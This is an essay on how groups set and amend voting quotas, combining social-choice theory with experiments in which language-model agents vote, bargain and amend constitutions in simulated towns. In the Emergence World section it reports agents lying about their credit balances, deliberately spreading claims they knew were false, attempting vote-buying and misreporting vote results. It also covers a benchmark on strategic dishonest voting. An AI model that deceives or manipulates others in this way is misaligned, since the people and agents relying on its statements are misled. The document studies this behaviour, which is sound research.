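*In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020) proposes a principle that rules this out. The paper starts with a group that has no voting rule. To avoid the regress of voting on how to vote, it supposes that the members first agree on some axioms and then accept whatever rule follows from them.

Three of the axioms require that the votes always settle whether a proposal passes, that an extra yes vote never defeats it, and that it doesn't matter who cast which vote. The result then depends only on the number of yes votes, so the rule must be a quota. The next axiom prevents two incompatible proposals from both passing. This rules out any quota that two separate groups could each meet, so with ten agents the quota must be at least six. The last axiom requires starting with the lowest remaining quota, which is a simple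 majority.

This last step is the least obvious. The paper mentions unanimity as a possible replacement, and agents content with the status quo would have good reason to prefer it.

The paper adds posterior consistency, an "anti-hypocrisy" axiom that requires a change of quota to pass under the new quota as well as the old one. This only makes a difference when a group raises its quota, because the new requirement is then stricter than the old one. Under this axiom, the six agents who wanted an amendment quota of ten would have needed all ten votes to adopt it.

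Together with a preference for the option that most agents like best, this gives a definite procedure. Each agent names its ideal quota.

- The quota rises to the highest number *k* for which at least *k* agents want a quota of *k* or more.
- If it can't rise, it falls to the lowest number that enough agents want to reach or go below, where "enough" is the current quota.
- Otherwise it stays where it is.

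Suppose two of ten agents want a quota of six, two want seven, three want eight, one wants nine and two want ten. They start with simple majority, which is six. Eight agents want at least seven, so the quota rises to seven. Only six want at least eight, which is too few to meet a quota of eight, so it stays at seven. Without posterior consistency, those six could have used the original quota of six to impose a quota of eight.

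Suppose designers had imposed a quota of nine on the same agents. Seven of them want a lower one, but lowering it takes nine votes, so it stays at nine. The procedure therefore protects a quota that the agents would never have reached by themselves.

Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2021), in *How to Amend a Constitution?*, recognise that a group can get stuck at a bad quota in this way. They propose always moving to the quota that the group would have reached from simple majority, whatever quota is in force. In the example, the quota would drop from nine to seven, and no agent could get a better result by misreporting its ideal quota. They admit that some voters may object to a direct drop, as the agents who wanted ten might here. A designer who chose nine to protect someone outside the group would object too.

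California came close to adopting posterior consistency as law. ACA 13, a constitutional amendment proposed by the California Legislature (2023), would have required any initiative that raised the vote needed to pass other measures to win the highest vote it imposed on them. According to the law firm Burke, Williams & Sorensen (2026), a deal in June 2026 removed from the November ballot both ACA 13 and a tax initiative that ACA 13 would have required to win two thirds of the vote.

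### Proposals richer than a yes or no

A constitution also contains budgets, boards and texts, which agents can change in many ways at once. *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2026) extends the approach to these by giving each part of the constitution its own measure of distance and its own threshold. Each member votes by naming its ideal version, and members may then submit compromises from any source, including an AI mediator. A member supports a proposal if it is closer to that member's ideal than the status quo is. Among the proposals that reach the threshold, the procedure picks the one with the highest score, based on how much closer it comes to the members' ideals.

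In one example, a cooperative of five charges a 20% commission, and its members prefer 10%, 15%, 18%, 22% and 25%. With a majority threshold, 18% passes, because three members' preferred rates are closer to it than to 20%. If the constitution protected the commission with a two-thirds threshold, a change would take four votes. None of the five preferred rates has that much support, so the commission would stay at 20%.

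Shapiro and Talmon prove that a single vote can't run into a Condorcet cycle, because the procedure compares each proposal only with the status quo. The guarantee doesn't extend to a series of votes, because each winner becomes the new status quo.

The paper's example of a threshold change also shows how easily the two levels get confused. The same cooperative requires two thirds, or four votes, for constitutional amendments, but it raises its budget threshold from one half to three fifths with only three supporters, because a threshold change needs only the share that the new threshold requires. The change has no practical effect, since one half and three fifths both mean three votes in a group of five. A program that counted these votes would have to specify which requirement applied.

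### What unanimity can and cannot protect

Gafni applies the two-level idea to rules that may give agents unequal votes, and asks which ordinary rules would survive whatever belief the agents share about future decisions. If changing the ordinary rule takes unanimity and indifferent agents vote against change, a rule survives exactly when, under every such belief, no alternative would make every agent better off.

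Many rules that look well protected can be amended even when amendments require unanimity, because every agent expects to gain from the change. Suppose ten agents run on three models, four on one and three on each of the others. Ordinary decisions take eight votes, and changing that quota takes all ten. The agents expect two of the models to support each future proposal and the third to oppose it, with each model equally likely to be the opponent. Two models have at most seven votes between them, so every proposal will fail, and each agent will get its way only when its own model is the opponent, which is a third of the time. With a quota of six, every proposal would pass and each agent would get its way two thirds of the time. All ten therefore vote to lower the quota.

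If amendments require unanimous agreement, simple majority rule survives, but so does dictatorship, because the dictator would refuse any change. The requirement protects a rule as long as at least one agent benefits from keeping it, however badly the others do.

### Can ordinary votes empty the higher rule?

Gafni is sceptical of two-level constitutions for a more practical reason. Unless the constitution is carefully designed, the ordinary voting rule also covers budgets, appointments and emergencies, and a majority can use those powers to turn the higher rule into "a dead letter".

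Suppose a society of ten agents needs six votes for ordinary decisions and nine to amend its cap of 100 hours of computing time. Six agents who want more time can't repeal the cap, but they have enough votes to appoint a new record keeper who counts every two hours as one, cut the budget of the agent that reports overuse, or declare an emergency during which the cap doesn't apply. They can then exceed the cap without amending it.

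The best reply is to require the higher quota for changes to anything that could defeat the protected rule. Shapiro and Talmon offer a test that covers part of this: a component is constitutional if changing it alone would alter which amendments to some other component can pass. Membership and the method of counting votes meet this test, so a bare majority couldn't change them. The appointment of the record keeper doesn't, because it affects how the cap applies and not how the agents can amend it. A designer would need a broader test that also covered measurement, reporting and exceptions.

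Software can check whether some rules are followed. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) describes the self-amending rules of Cardano, a blockchain whose users vote on how to run it and how to spend its treasury. A script can check that total withdrawals stay below a limit, but a person may have to judge whether a proposal fits the community's goals. Similarly, if a program measures processor time directly and stops at 100 hours, the six agents have no record keeper to replace. If the rule instead allows computing time only for useful work, someone has to decide what counts as useful, and the majority can choose who decides.

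I think Gafni's objection is right about rules that need interpretation but much weaker for numerical limits, provided that the agents can't vote on the program that enforces those limits. Cardano's designers still list two related questions as open. One is whether rules about rule changes should be harder to modify than other rules, and the other is whether anyone can prove that some body will always be able to propose an amendment.

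### The cost of making amendments hard

Any power moved under the higher quota becomes easier to block. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) simulates a parliament in which some legislators have no party. Once there are enough of these independents under a two-thirds quota, the share of proposals that pass falls sharply and the parliament achieves almost nothing.

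A high quota also makes mistaken rules harder to correct. If amending the spending cap takes nine votes out of ten, two agents can preserve a cap that the designers set too low. The fixed constitution that Niranjani and colleagues tested similarly kept requiring full contributions after contributing had become wasteful.

People who can't change a rule may also stop respecting it. Abramowitz and colleagues warn that a constitution that is too easy to amend may change constantly, while one that is too hard to amend may provoke a revolt. They distinguish an "evolution", which passes under the rule in force, from a "revolution", which would pass only under the rule its supporters want. If seven of ten agents want to replace a quota of nine with a simple majority, they have enough votes under the new rule but not the old one, and they may act as if the new rule already applied.

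In 2013 and 2017, a simple majority of US senators used the "nuclear option" to reinterpret the rule that required 60 votes to end debate on nominations, so that a majority was enough. They didn't change the text of the rule, so they didn't need the votes to amend it.

Whether agents could do the same depends on how their designers built the rule. A majority of agents can ignore a quota that exists only in a document, but if a program counts the votes and blocks any change that falls short, they would have to bypass the program. Enforcing the quota this way reduces the risk of revolt but also makes a bad rule harder to escape.

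### Who sets the amendment quota?

The amendment quota is itself a rule, so a constitution also needs a rule for changing it. Barbera and Jackson note that a constitution could add a third quota for amending the pair (*s*, *S*), then a fourth for amending the third, and so on. Their model in effect stops this regress by using *S* at every higher level.

If the levels have different quotas, the lowest quota among the levels above *s* determines how well *s* is protected. Suppose ordinary decisions take six votes, changing that quota takes nine, and changing the nine-vote requirement takes seven. Seven agents can first lower that requirement to seven and then change the ordinary quota. Adding another level helps only if its quota is at least as high as that of the level below.

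Abramowitz and colleagues start from axioms, so the disagreement becomes one about the axioms. An agent that rejects the preference for a low starting quota has no reason to accept simple majority.

Designers who set the initial quota for amendments at nine out of ten can't justify it by saying that the agents would have agreed to it, because agents who accepted these axioms would have started at six. A better justification would have to rest on the interests of people who have no vote.

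## How do language-model agents vote?

To predict what a group will do with its rules, the theory assumes that each voter has stable preferences, votes according to them unless misreporting them would get a better outcome, decides independently of the others, and responds to what a proposal would do rather than to its wording or its place in a list. People only roughly fit this description. Language models are easier to check, because an experimenter can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times and change one detail.

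### The form of the ballot

An early comparison of agents with human voters used a participatory budget, in which residents vote on how to spend city money. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) started from an online experiment in which 180 university students in Zurich divided 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 projects. They gave the same list and voting instructions to 180 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 on LLaMA-2. There were four kinds of ballot: approve any number of projects, approve exactly five, rank five, or spread ten points across projects.

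A group with stable preferences should rank the projects similarly on every ballot. The study measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The students averaged 0.81, GPT-4 0.71 and LLaMA-2 about 0.45. LLaMA-2 agents also often assigned more than the ten points allowed.

The order of the list mattered too. When the researchers reversed it, the LLaMA-2 agents' new ranking had a τ of −0.2 with their old one, so almost nothing of the original result survived. GPT-4 coped better with a reversed list, but when the projects kept their places and only their ID numbers were reversed, some of its least popular projects rose towards the top. Neither model simply favoured whatever came first, so a designer could not correct the result by discounting early items. Each agent also gave a convincing reason for its vote, and the shift showed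 up only in the totals. (The students all saw one order, so the study can't say whether people would have done better.)

Yang and colleagues then gave each agent a persona, a short description built from one student's survey answers. This raised the agreement between GPT-4's group ranking and the students' from 0.39 to 0.54. The personas also made the GPT-4 agents more self-interested than the students, giving a larger share of their votes to their own district or favourite type of project. The students gave a little under half. A few sentences of description can therefore change an agent's preferences, which the theory takes as given.

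Both models date from 2023, so the sizes of these effects are out of date. The method is still useful, and a designer could repeat it on any model by shuffling a list of proposed rules and counting how many votes change.

### Who backs whom

The agents in *NomicLaw* vote repeatedly on rules they write themselves, whereas the Zurich agents voted once, on projects. The name comes from Nomic, a game whose players amend its rules, although the voting method in *NomicLaw* is fixed. The agents read a legal dilemma about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent drafts a rule, argues for it and votes for one of the drafts, which may be its own. A winning draft earns its author ten points. If the vote is tied or everyone votes for their own draft, the authors get five points each.

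The experiment used ten open models and four dilemmas. Mixed groups had ten agents, one per model, and played 24 games. Same-model groups had five copies and played one game per dilemma.

| Average share | Mixed groups of ten | Same-model groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that changed between rounds | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Votes returned to an agent that gave support in the round before | 0.16 | 0.45 |
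| Rounds in which an agent joined or left the winning side | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The table doesn't show that copies form loyal coalitions and strangers form shifting ones. The drafts are new in every round, so a changed vote means that an agent backed a different author, not that it changed its mind about a rule. An agent that picked a draft at random would also back a different author more often in a group of ten (90% of the time) than in a group of five (80%), which accounts for some of the gap between 0.72 and 0.43, but not most of it.

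Much of the rest may come from agents voting for themselves. In mixed groups, the share of such votes ranged from 3% for Gemma 3 to 44% for Llama 3. In groups of copies of the same model, it reached 74% for Qwen 3 and 87% for Llama 2. An agent that always votes for its own draft never changes its vote, so it looks loyal. The study counts exactly one voting link per agent in every round, so the count includes self-votes. If the reciprocity measure also includes them, an agent that keeps voting for itself counts as returning a favour.

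Voting for oneself is not a sign of distrust under this scoring either, because agents in a group of five get five points each if they all do it. If one draft wins, the group shares ten points, an average of two each.

A coalition in the theory's sense is a set of voters who expect to gain from the same change. NomicLaw can't show whether agents would form one, because its agents have no stake in what the rules contain. It does show fairly well that equal votes don't bring equal influence. Over 120 rounds in mixed groups, drafts by DeepSeek-R1 won 21 times, while drafts by Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won once each. Differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The same-model groups played too few games for this kind of test.

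### Agreement without instruction

Copies of one model tend to vote alike even when they can't communicate, which is enough to remove much of the protection a high quota provides. Agents that can see each other's votes have a second reason to agree.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, randomly gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it the current opinions of all the others, and asked it to choose again. They didn't ask the agents to agree or offer them a reward for agreeing. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus ended up unanimous in all 20 simulations, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

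One formula fits nearly all the models. If *m* is the lead of the first opinion, meaning its share minus the other's share, an agent picks that opinion with probability

P(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where β is the "majority force", the strength of the pull towards the larger side. Suppose 60% of a group holds the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. With a β of 0, the agent tosses a coin. With a β of 1, it picks the majority's opinion 60% of the time, which only reproduces the existing split. With a β of 2, it does so 69% of the time, so the majority grows, and the group drifts towards a split of about 98 to 2. A β of 1 is therefore the dividing line between groups that stay divided and groups that lean to one side. Complete agreement takes a somewhat higher β, and more in larger groups.

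For most models β fell as the group grew, so agreement became very unlikely above a certain group size. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group tested.

Newer models may have no such limit. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, estimated the same curve for six models and found that the majority's pull didn't fade with group size for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek. It did fade for GPT-4o, but not when Itkin added the number of agents on each side to the instructions, which suggests that the older models were losing count in a long list of opinions. De Marzo and colleagues had rejected this explanation because the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks whatever the length of the list. Itkin also found much higher limits than they did for some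 of the same models, around 900 agents for GPT-4o, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Despite these disagreements, voting software that displays a running tally probably makes agents follow the majority more, and a secret ballot with simultaneous votes removes that influence.

The agents had no reason to prefer either opinion. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that they also had no memory, the same information and nothing at stake. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of indifferent voters. Gafni's results about unequal votes depend heavily on such voters, and some assume that they keep the status quo. Agents like these would not reliably do so. They would go with whichever side was ahead, so the first few votes could decide the result.

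Agents can also make the same mistake because they have read the same thing. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) gave five agents feeds of true statements that suggested an unsupported rumour, then combined their verdicts by majority vote. The groups still accepted between 60% and 75% of the rumours, depending on the model. A further model that reviewed the feed and all five reports did little better, accepting 58% to 70%. A vote on whether a spending cap is still needed could be manipulated in the same way.

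### Small groups that turn a large one

Every agent in those simulations could be swayed. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies what happens when a few agents never change their choice. The agents met in random pairs, and each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last few meetings but was not told that a wider population existed.

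With 24 agents and ten letters, the whole population settled on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents did the same. The choice of letter was far from random. When the options were Q and M, M won in all 40 populations, even though a single Llama 3.1 agent with no memory showed no detectable preference, picking M 50.8% of the time.

The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times, picked M next 85% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history picked Q only 45% of the time. This complicates the theory of self-stable quotas, which starts from each voter's own probability of favouring a change. Even if testing agents one at a time measures those probabilities correctly, the resulting prediction for the group can be wrong.

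The researchers next added committed agents to populations that had already agreed on a letter. These agents always played the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert everyone else. The "strong" letter is the one that populations tended to choose by themselves.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn the strong letter | Needed to overturn the weak letter |
|---|---|---|---|
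| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The minority needed to overturn a convention ranges from two thirds of the population down to one agent in 48, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weak letter without any such minority. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25%. For language models, the threshold depends on the model and on which convention the minority is trying to overturn.

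Five committed agents out of 24 would be eight votes short of a majority, but changing a convention does not require a set number of votes. This matters for rules that need interpretation, such as one that allows computing time only for useful work. If what counts as useful depends on the agents' shared practice, a handful of stubborn agents might shift that practice without proposing an amendment. However, agents lose nothing by agreeing on a letter and gain 100 points. An agent that stood to lose computing time under the new interpretation would have a reason to resist that these agents lacked.

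### Does the voting rule change the outcome?

How language-model agents vote depends mostly on whether they have different goals. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), groups of three agents, all running on the same Llama 3 model, debated questions with right answers. The paper compared four kinds of vote with three consensus rules, which ended the debate once more than 50%, more than 66% or all of the agents agreed.

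Raising the threshold for agreement made almost no difference to scores, with unanimity within 2.3 points of majority consensus on all six sets of questions. (In a group of three, two agents make up 66.7%, which is enough to meet both of the lower thresholds.) Requiring unanimity didn't cause much delay either. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) reports that on one set of general-knowledge questions, 80% of debates reached a majority in the first round and 60% reached unanimity.

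Voting groups averaged 55% on murder mysteries, against 28% for consensus groups, while consensus groups scored one to five points higher on tests of knowledge. But the voting groups always talked for three rounds before voting, and the consensus groups could stop after one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule.

When interests conflict, the quota strongly affects which offers pass. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026, not the Ali of the agenda-setting papers) had three GPT-4.1 agents each try to get the best payoff for the group it represented. One agent chose the final offer, all three voted on it, and if it failed, every group received a fallback payment. In games with conflicting interests, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and each left at least one group worse off than the fallback. All 15 would have failed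 if the same votes had needed to be unanimous. When the agents played under a unanimity rule, only two offers passed, and both benefited every group. Dixon and Holden describe this trade-off, in which a higher quota reduces oppression but increases deadlock.

The form of the ballot can matter even when agents share a goal. Approval voting produced no decision in 59% of Kaesberg and colleagues' debates, because the agents tended to approve every answer, which left the answers tied. Language models don't always approve so freely. In the Zurich experiment, GPT-4 agents typically approved five of 24 projects, half as many as the students did.

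Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, gave four agents different teaching roles and had them vote on which of their replies to send to a simulated student. The agent whose role was to make students reflect on their own reasoning won 48% of the votes in which agents spread points across the replies, but 19% of those in which they ranked them. Discussion also had a large effect. Under every rule, the reply that led before the agents criticised and revised their proposals lost the final vote more than half the time. Qiu and Gill ran each rule in separate conversations, so some of the difference between rules may come from differences in the proposals. Recounting one set of rankings under several rules would show how much.

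Condorcet methods, which choose the option that beats every other head to head if one exists, have had less attention. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (2024) includes two of them, minimax and ranked pairs, among ten methods for groups of models. For agenda control, the relevant figure is how often the agents' rankings form a cycle, which accuracy scores don't measure.

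Leaving the voting rule unstated is also risky, because a society that asks an agent to "sum up what the group wants" then lets the agent choose the rule. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), models had to pick an option for a group based on its members' preferences. When the instructions named a rule, GPT, Claude and Qwen applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. When no rule was named, GPT's choices agreed with one of the study's two reference rules 95.5% of the time, Qwen's 59.2% and Claude's 43.9%.

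### Sincere votes and strategic ones

In Ali's second set of games, the agents voted just as the theory predicts, but their proposals were quite different from what it predicts. The agents ran on Qwen3-Next-80B and played under a unanimity rule. One agent asked for a plan, a second chose which plan to put to the vote, and all three voted. The table gives the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting agent's group | Third group |
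|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another option | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The proposer offered the plan that gave its own group 77 points. The requesting agent, whose group would have lost nine points, voted no, and everyone got the fallback. A proposer that anticipated the vote would have chosen the last plan, which gives its group 57 points and gives all three agents a reason to vote yes.

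Proposers won approval for a plan that benefited everyone in only six of 60 games. When Ali showed them how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31 of 60. Even that is no better than chance, because two of the four plans in every game benefited everyone. Across both versions of the games, voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the agent whose group would lose vetoed each of the other 83.

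The voters' results slightly overstate how accurately agents vote, because Ali chose this model after a screening test that a smaller one failed, and the software showed each voter its own payoff next to the fallback. Agents that must work out for themselves how a rule change would affect them could easily vote less accurately. The proposers' failure is more informative, because they could see all the payoffs. An agent with sole control of the agenda may be less dangerous than the theory suggests, at least until it has a better way to predict votes.

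A dishonest vote gains nothing in a single choice between an offer and a fallback, so none of this tests strategic voting. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* does test it, using 600 small elections among three to five options under five voting rules. The model sees the other four ballots, and a program checks every ballot the model could cast. In half the elections, a dishonest ballot would get the model a better result, and in the rest an honest ballot is best. The study also varies the instructions, for instance by reminding the model that honest voting matters.

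So far the benchmark has reference scores but no results for language models. A voter that fills in ballots at random finds a profitable lie in 22% of the elections that contain one, so a model has to beat that figure before its dishonest votes count as strategy. It must also avoid lying when there is nothing to gain, whereas the random voter lies in 93% of such elections. The study's review of earlier work found no peer-reviewed measurements of this kind for language models. It is therefore still unknown whether nine agents would see through a coordinator's three-step agenda, though the proposers' failure to foresee a single veto gives some reason to doubt it.

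## What happened when agent societies could change their starting rules?

In Project Sid and Emergence World, language-model agents started with a written constitution and could change it by vote. The Project Sid agents voted on a tax in a Minecraft village. Emergence World ran five towns that began with the same five articles. The village and three of the towns amended their rules, but it is less clear how much of the change came from the agents themselves and whether the voting rule affected it.

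### A tax in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) put 29 agents into each simulation. Twenty-five were "constituents", who paid tax and voted. Three were "influencers", who argued about the tax, and one was an election manager, who ran the vote from a remote location. The constitution required each constituent to deposit 20% of its inventory in a community chest each tax season. Each run lasted 20 minutes, with five tax seasons before the constitution changed and five after.

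Five minutes into the run, the constituents and influencers gave their opinions of the constitution. A minute later the election manager turned these opinions into a list of amendments, and the constituents voted yes, no or abstain on each. A language model then rewrote the constitution to include the amendments that passed, and all the agents received the new text halfway through the run.

The constituents could not draft amendments, so the election manager controlled the agenda, although it was instructed to reflect all the opinions it received. The paper doesn't state a quota. The constitution didn't govern the schedule, the drafting or the counting, so amending its text could not have changed them.

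Nobody enforced the tax either. The simulation had no police because they would have made it more complicated, though in several runs an agent whose occupation was guard chose to stand by the chests. The constituents still paid about 20% on average before the vote. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the required rate fell from 20% to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. Over four runs with each kind of influencer, payments rose after the vote when the influencers supported the tax and fell when they opposed it.

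Ahn and colleagues also ran two comparisons, again with four runs for each kind of influencer, for a total of 24 runs. In one, the constitution stayed the same whatever amendments the agents wanted. Payments stayed the same too, even though the influencers were still lobbying. This is good evidence that the influencers affected payments by getting the law changed, not by persuading agents to ignore it. In the other comparison, the agents lacked the software modules for social awareness, goals and checking their actions against events. Their payments rose after the vote whichever side the influencers took.

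The experimenters had decided which way the influencers would push, and roughly how far. The configuration for Thorin, an anti-tax influencer, includes the belief that the rate "should be around 5-10%", the range the village adopted. Lira, a pro-tax influencer, believes that it should be at least 25% and that not paying is extremely selfish. Every run had three influencers, all on the same side, so the experiment can't show what the constituents would have done with the tax by themselves. But it does show that three committed advocates can get an imposed rule changed when the voters have no strong view of their own, much as small committed minorities overturned conventions in the letter-matching game.

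### Five towns with the same constitution

In Emergence World, any agent could draft a proposal at the town hall, and there were no appointed lobbyists. Akkil and colleagues ran five towns with the same roles, starting resources and rules. Four towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini). The fifth had three Grok agents, three Gemini agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

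Besides the 70% rule for amendments, the constitution's first article states that the document is not final. The other articles require agents to take part in votes, base their standing on what they contribute, let them change their identity but keep them responsible for past actions, and explain how to earn credits.

| Town | Voting | Articles added | Agents alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
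| Claude | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 10 |
| Gemini | A moderate number of votes, 55% to 85% in favour | 12 | 10 |
| Mixed | The most participation, with approval near 55% | 15 | 3 |
| Grok | Few proposals, with high approval | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Some proposals but no votes | 0 | 0 |

(Press coverage got some of this wrong. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, describes all 332 votes as votes in favour and reports that only the Claude town kept its whole population.)

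The Claude town passed twelve measures on its first day. They included a tax on inactive agents, a requirement that public research claims be testable, reputation scores and a market for exchanging credits. Agents later added articles on subjects such as accountability for wagers.

Much of this content can be traced to text the designers wrote. The role description for Flora, the agent that proposed the inaction tax, included instructions to push for taxes, bounties and penalties, and to aim for an economy in which "doing nothing is expensive". The starting constitution already required evidence for any claimed discovery, which is close to the rule on testable claims. The agents also had a reason to make proposals of any kind, because the software tracked four needs for each agent, and having a proposal accepted replenished one of them, influence.

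The designers gave every town the same text, so that text can't explain why one town added 32 articles and another added none. But because the text prompted the agents, the content of their amendments is weak evidence of what agents would want without such prompting.

### What the 70% threshold did

Agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes, an average of 5.7 per proposal. A proposal needed six votes besides the proposer's, and in the paper's examples it passed as soon as it had them. Voting therefore probably closed at the sixth yes, before up to three agents had voted. If so, the 98% figure covers only the agents who voted early enough, and some of the others might have disagreed.

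Even so, 98% approval is very high for agents told not to "simply vote 'for' everything". Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, though they add that the number of votes suggests real engagement.

The 70% threshold could hardly have mattered in a town like this. If nine agents each independently vote yes with probability 0.98, at least six yes votes are almost certain, and even a unanimity rule would pass 83% of proposals. The threshold would matter more in a town where each vote has a 50% chance of being yes, roughly the mixed town's approval rate. There it would pass only a quarter of proposals, compared with half under a simple majority.

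Deaths can also change the number of votes required. Seventy percent of ten agents is seven, but 70% of three is 2.1, so the mixed town's three survivors would all have had to agree to any proposal if the rule counted only living agents. If it also counted the dead, they could not have passed anything. An agent society whose members can die therefore needs a rule for who counts towards the total. Otherwise, an imposed threshold may become much stricter without anyone voting to change it.

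Akkil and colleagues don't report any vote on the 70% threshold itself. According to Barbera and Jackson's theory, identical agents should prefer a simple majority, but how much they gain from it depends on how often they disagree. If each of ten agents independently favours 98% of proposals, lowering the quota from seven votes to six gives each agent its way on about six more decisions in a million. The Claude town had the votes to lower the threshold but almost nothing to gain, so the lack of a reported vote isn't much evidence that agents respect an amendment procedure. A town with more disagreement would be a better test.

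### Did the new laws bind anyone?

A separate language-model agent, the Town Hall Administrator, reviews each proposal for clarity and duplication before the vote and carries out those that pass. The residents can't see it, and it acts only when someone submits a proposal. It can amend the constitution, register a new tool, create or remove an agent, or change settings of the simulation. An agent can't ignore a vote to remove it, but it could ignore a new article in the constitution, which is only text. Akkil and colleagues didn't measure whether agents obeyed the articles they added.

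Few votes changed what the agents were able to do. The five towns registered two new tools between them, which agents used nine times in total. No town gained a new agent. The mixed town's agents proposed creating a colleague called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. The surviving agents spent several days preparing, and two published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. A proposal marked as implemented therefore may not have changed anything.

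No agent in the Claude town committed an assault, theft or arson at any point in the run, even before the town added new laws, so the absence of crime doesn't show that those laws worked. The town also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none when the credit ledger showed that it had some. The starting rules already banned deception, and the town had added its own rule on testable claims on the first day.

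One set of amendments does seem to have affected behaviour, though probably not as intended. Akkil and colleagues found 11 further messages in which Claude agents coordinated the spread of claims they had declared to be false, as experiments on how the others would react. The town's new articles on falsifiability rewarded experiments of this kind. (The researchers left these messages out of the 18 because it is debatable whether an approved experiment counts as a violation.)

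Agents were also sometimes wrong about the law. In the mixed town, Flora announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" after the town had rejected it. Thirty-seven hours after another proposal failed, an agent that had voted on it claimed it had passed. When a rule works only because agents believe it is in force, a false report of a vote could have the same effect as an amendment. A program that shows every agent the current rules and the result of each vote would remove most of this risk.

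Agents often tried to buy votes but rarely succeeded. Those in the Grok town alone made about 25 offers, but the researchers could confirm only two completed trades across all five towns. In one, two agents voted for each other's proposals without exchanging credits. In the other, the recipient publicly rejected the deal and returned the credits.

### What one run per model can show

Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and published one representative run of each. They report that each town's overall character stayed the same across repeats, though the numbers varied, and they make no statistical claims about which model is better.

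When comparing models, each town is a single observation, because its agents read each other's posts, remember past votes and live with earlier decisions. The 332 votes in the Claude town are therefore not independent, and the large number of votes doesn't make up for the small number of towns. A few agents can also dominate a town's totals. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents accounted for 216 of the 237 recorded violations.

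A single run shows that ten agents on one model can turn a constitution of five articles into one of 37 with almost no recorded dissent. One run is too little evidence that Claude agents usually add more articles than Gemini agents, or that the difference is close to 32 to 12. I put more weight on the biggest contrasts, such as that between a town that voted constantly and a town where nobody voted, because the researchers saw the same broad pattern in the repeats. Even these results come from particular versions of the models, which the researchers chose partly because they were cheap enough to run for fifteen days.

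### Charters that the agents could not amend

Other experiments compare institutions without letting the agents choose between them. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a political system of 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a journalist or media agent, and a mediator. Each agent in a political role had a detailed background with past traumas, fears and hidden aims. Over ten legislative sessions, the agents faced a 40% budget shortfall and later a water shortage.

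The designers chose between two options for each of three institutions:

- Elections used either first-past-the-post or proportional representation.
- The charter was either minimal and weakly enforced, or a set of principles added to the instructions of the legislators and the prime minister. These principles included minority participation and public welfare.
- Debate was either free or led by an AI mediator that suggested compromises.

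A program measured abuse of power by searching the agents' speeches, bills and media reports for self-serving or anti-democratic language and weighting each case by severity. The average score was 1.85 with the minimal charter and free debate, 0.92 with the charter of principles, and 0.45 with both the charter of principles and the mediator. Across these three setups, the average number of policies passed rose from two to six to nine.

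The differences are large, but the score partly measures whether agents repeat their instructions. A legislator whose instructions call for minority participation will probably talk less about silencing the minority, even if it would behave no differently when it had something to gain. Srinivasan and Patapati also ran each setup only a few times. All three setups in their results used first-past-the-post, so the results don't show whether the electoral system matters. Rehm adds that software didn't carry out any consequences of the elections.

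The agents had no procedure for amending the charter, and the scoring program treated some calls for rule change as misconduct. Its examples of abuse include a demand to change the rules "to prevent opposition delays". Such demands may be worth watching for, but this kind of measure could also penalize agents for proposing a sensible amendment.

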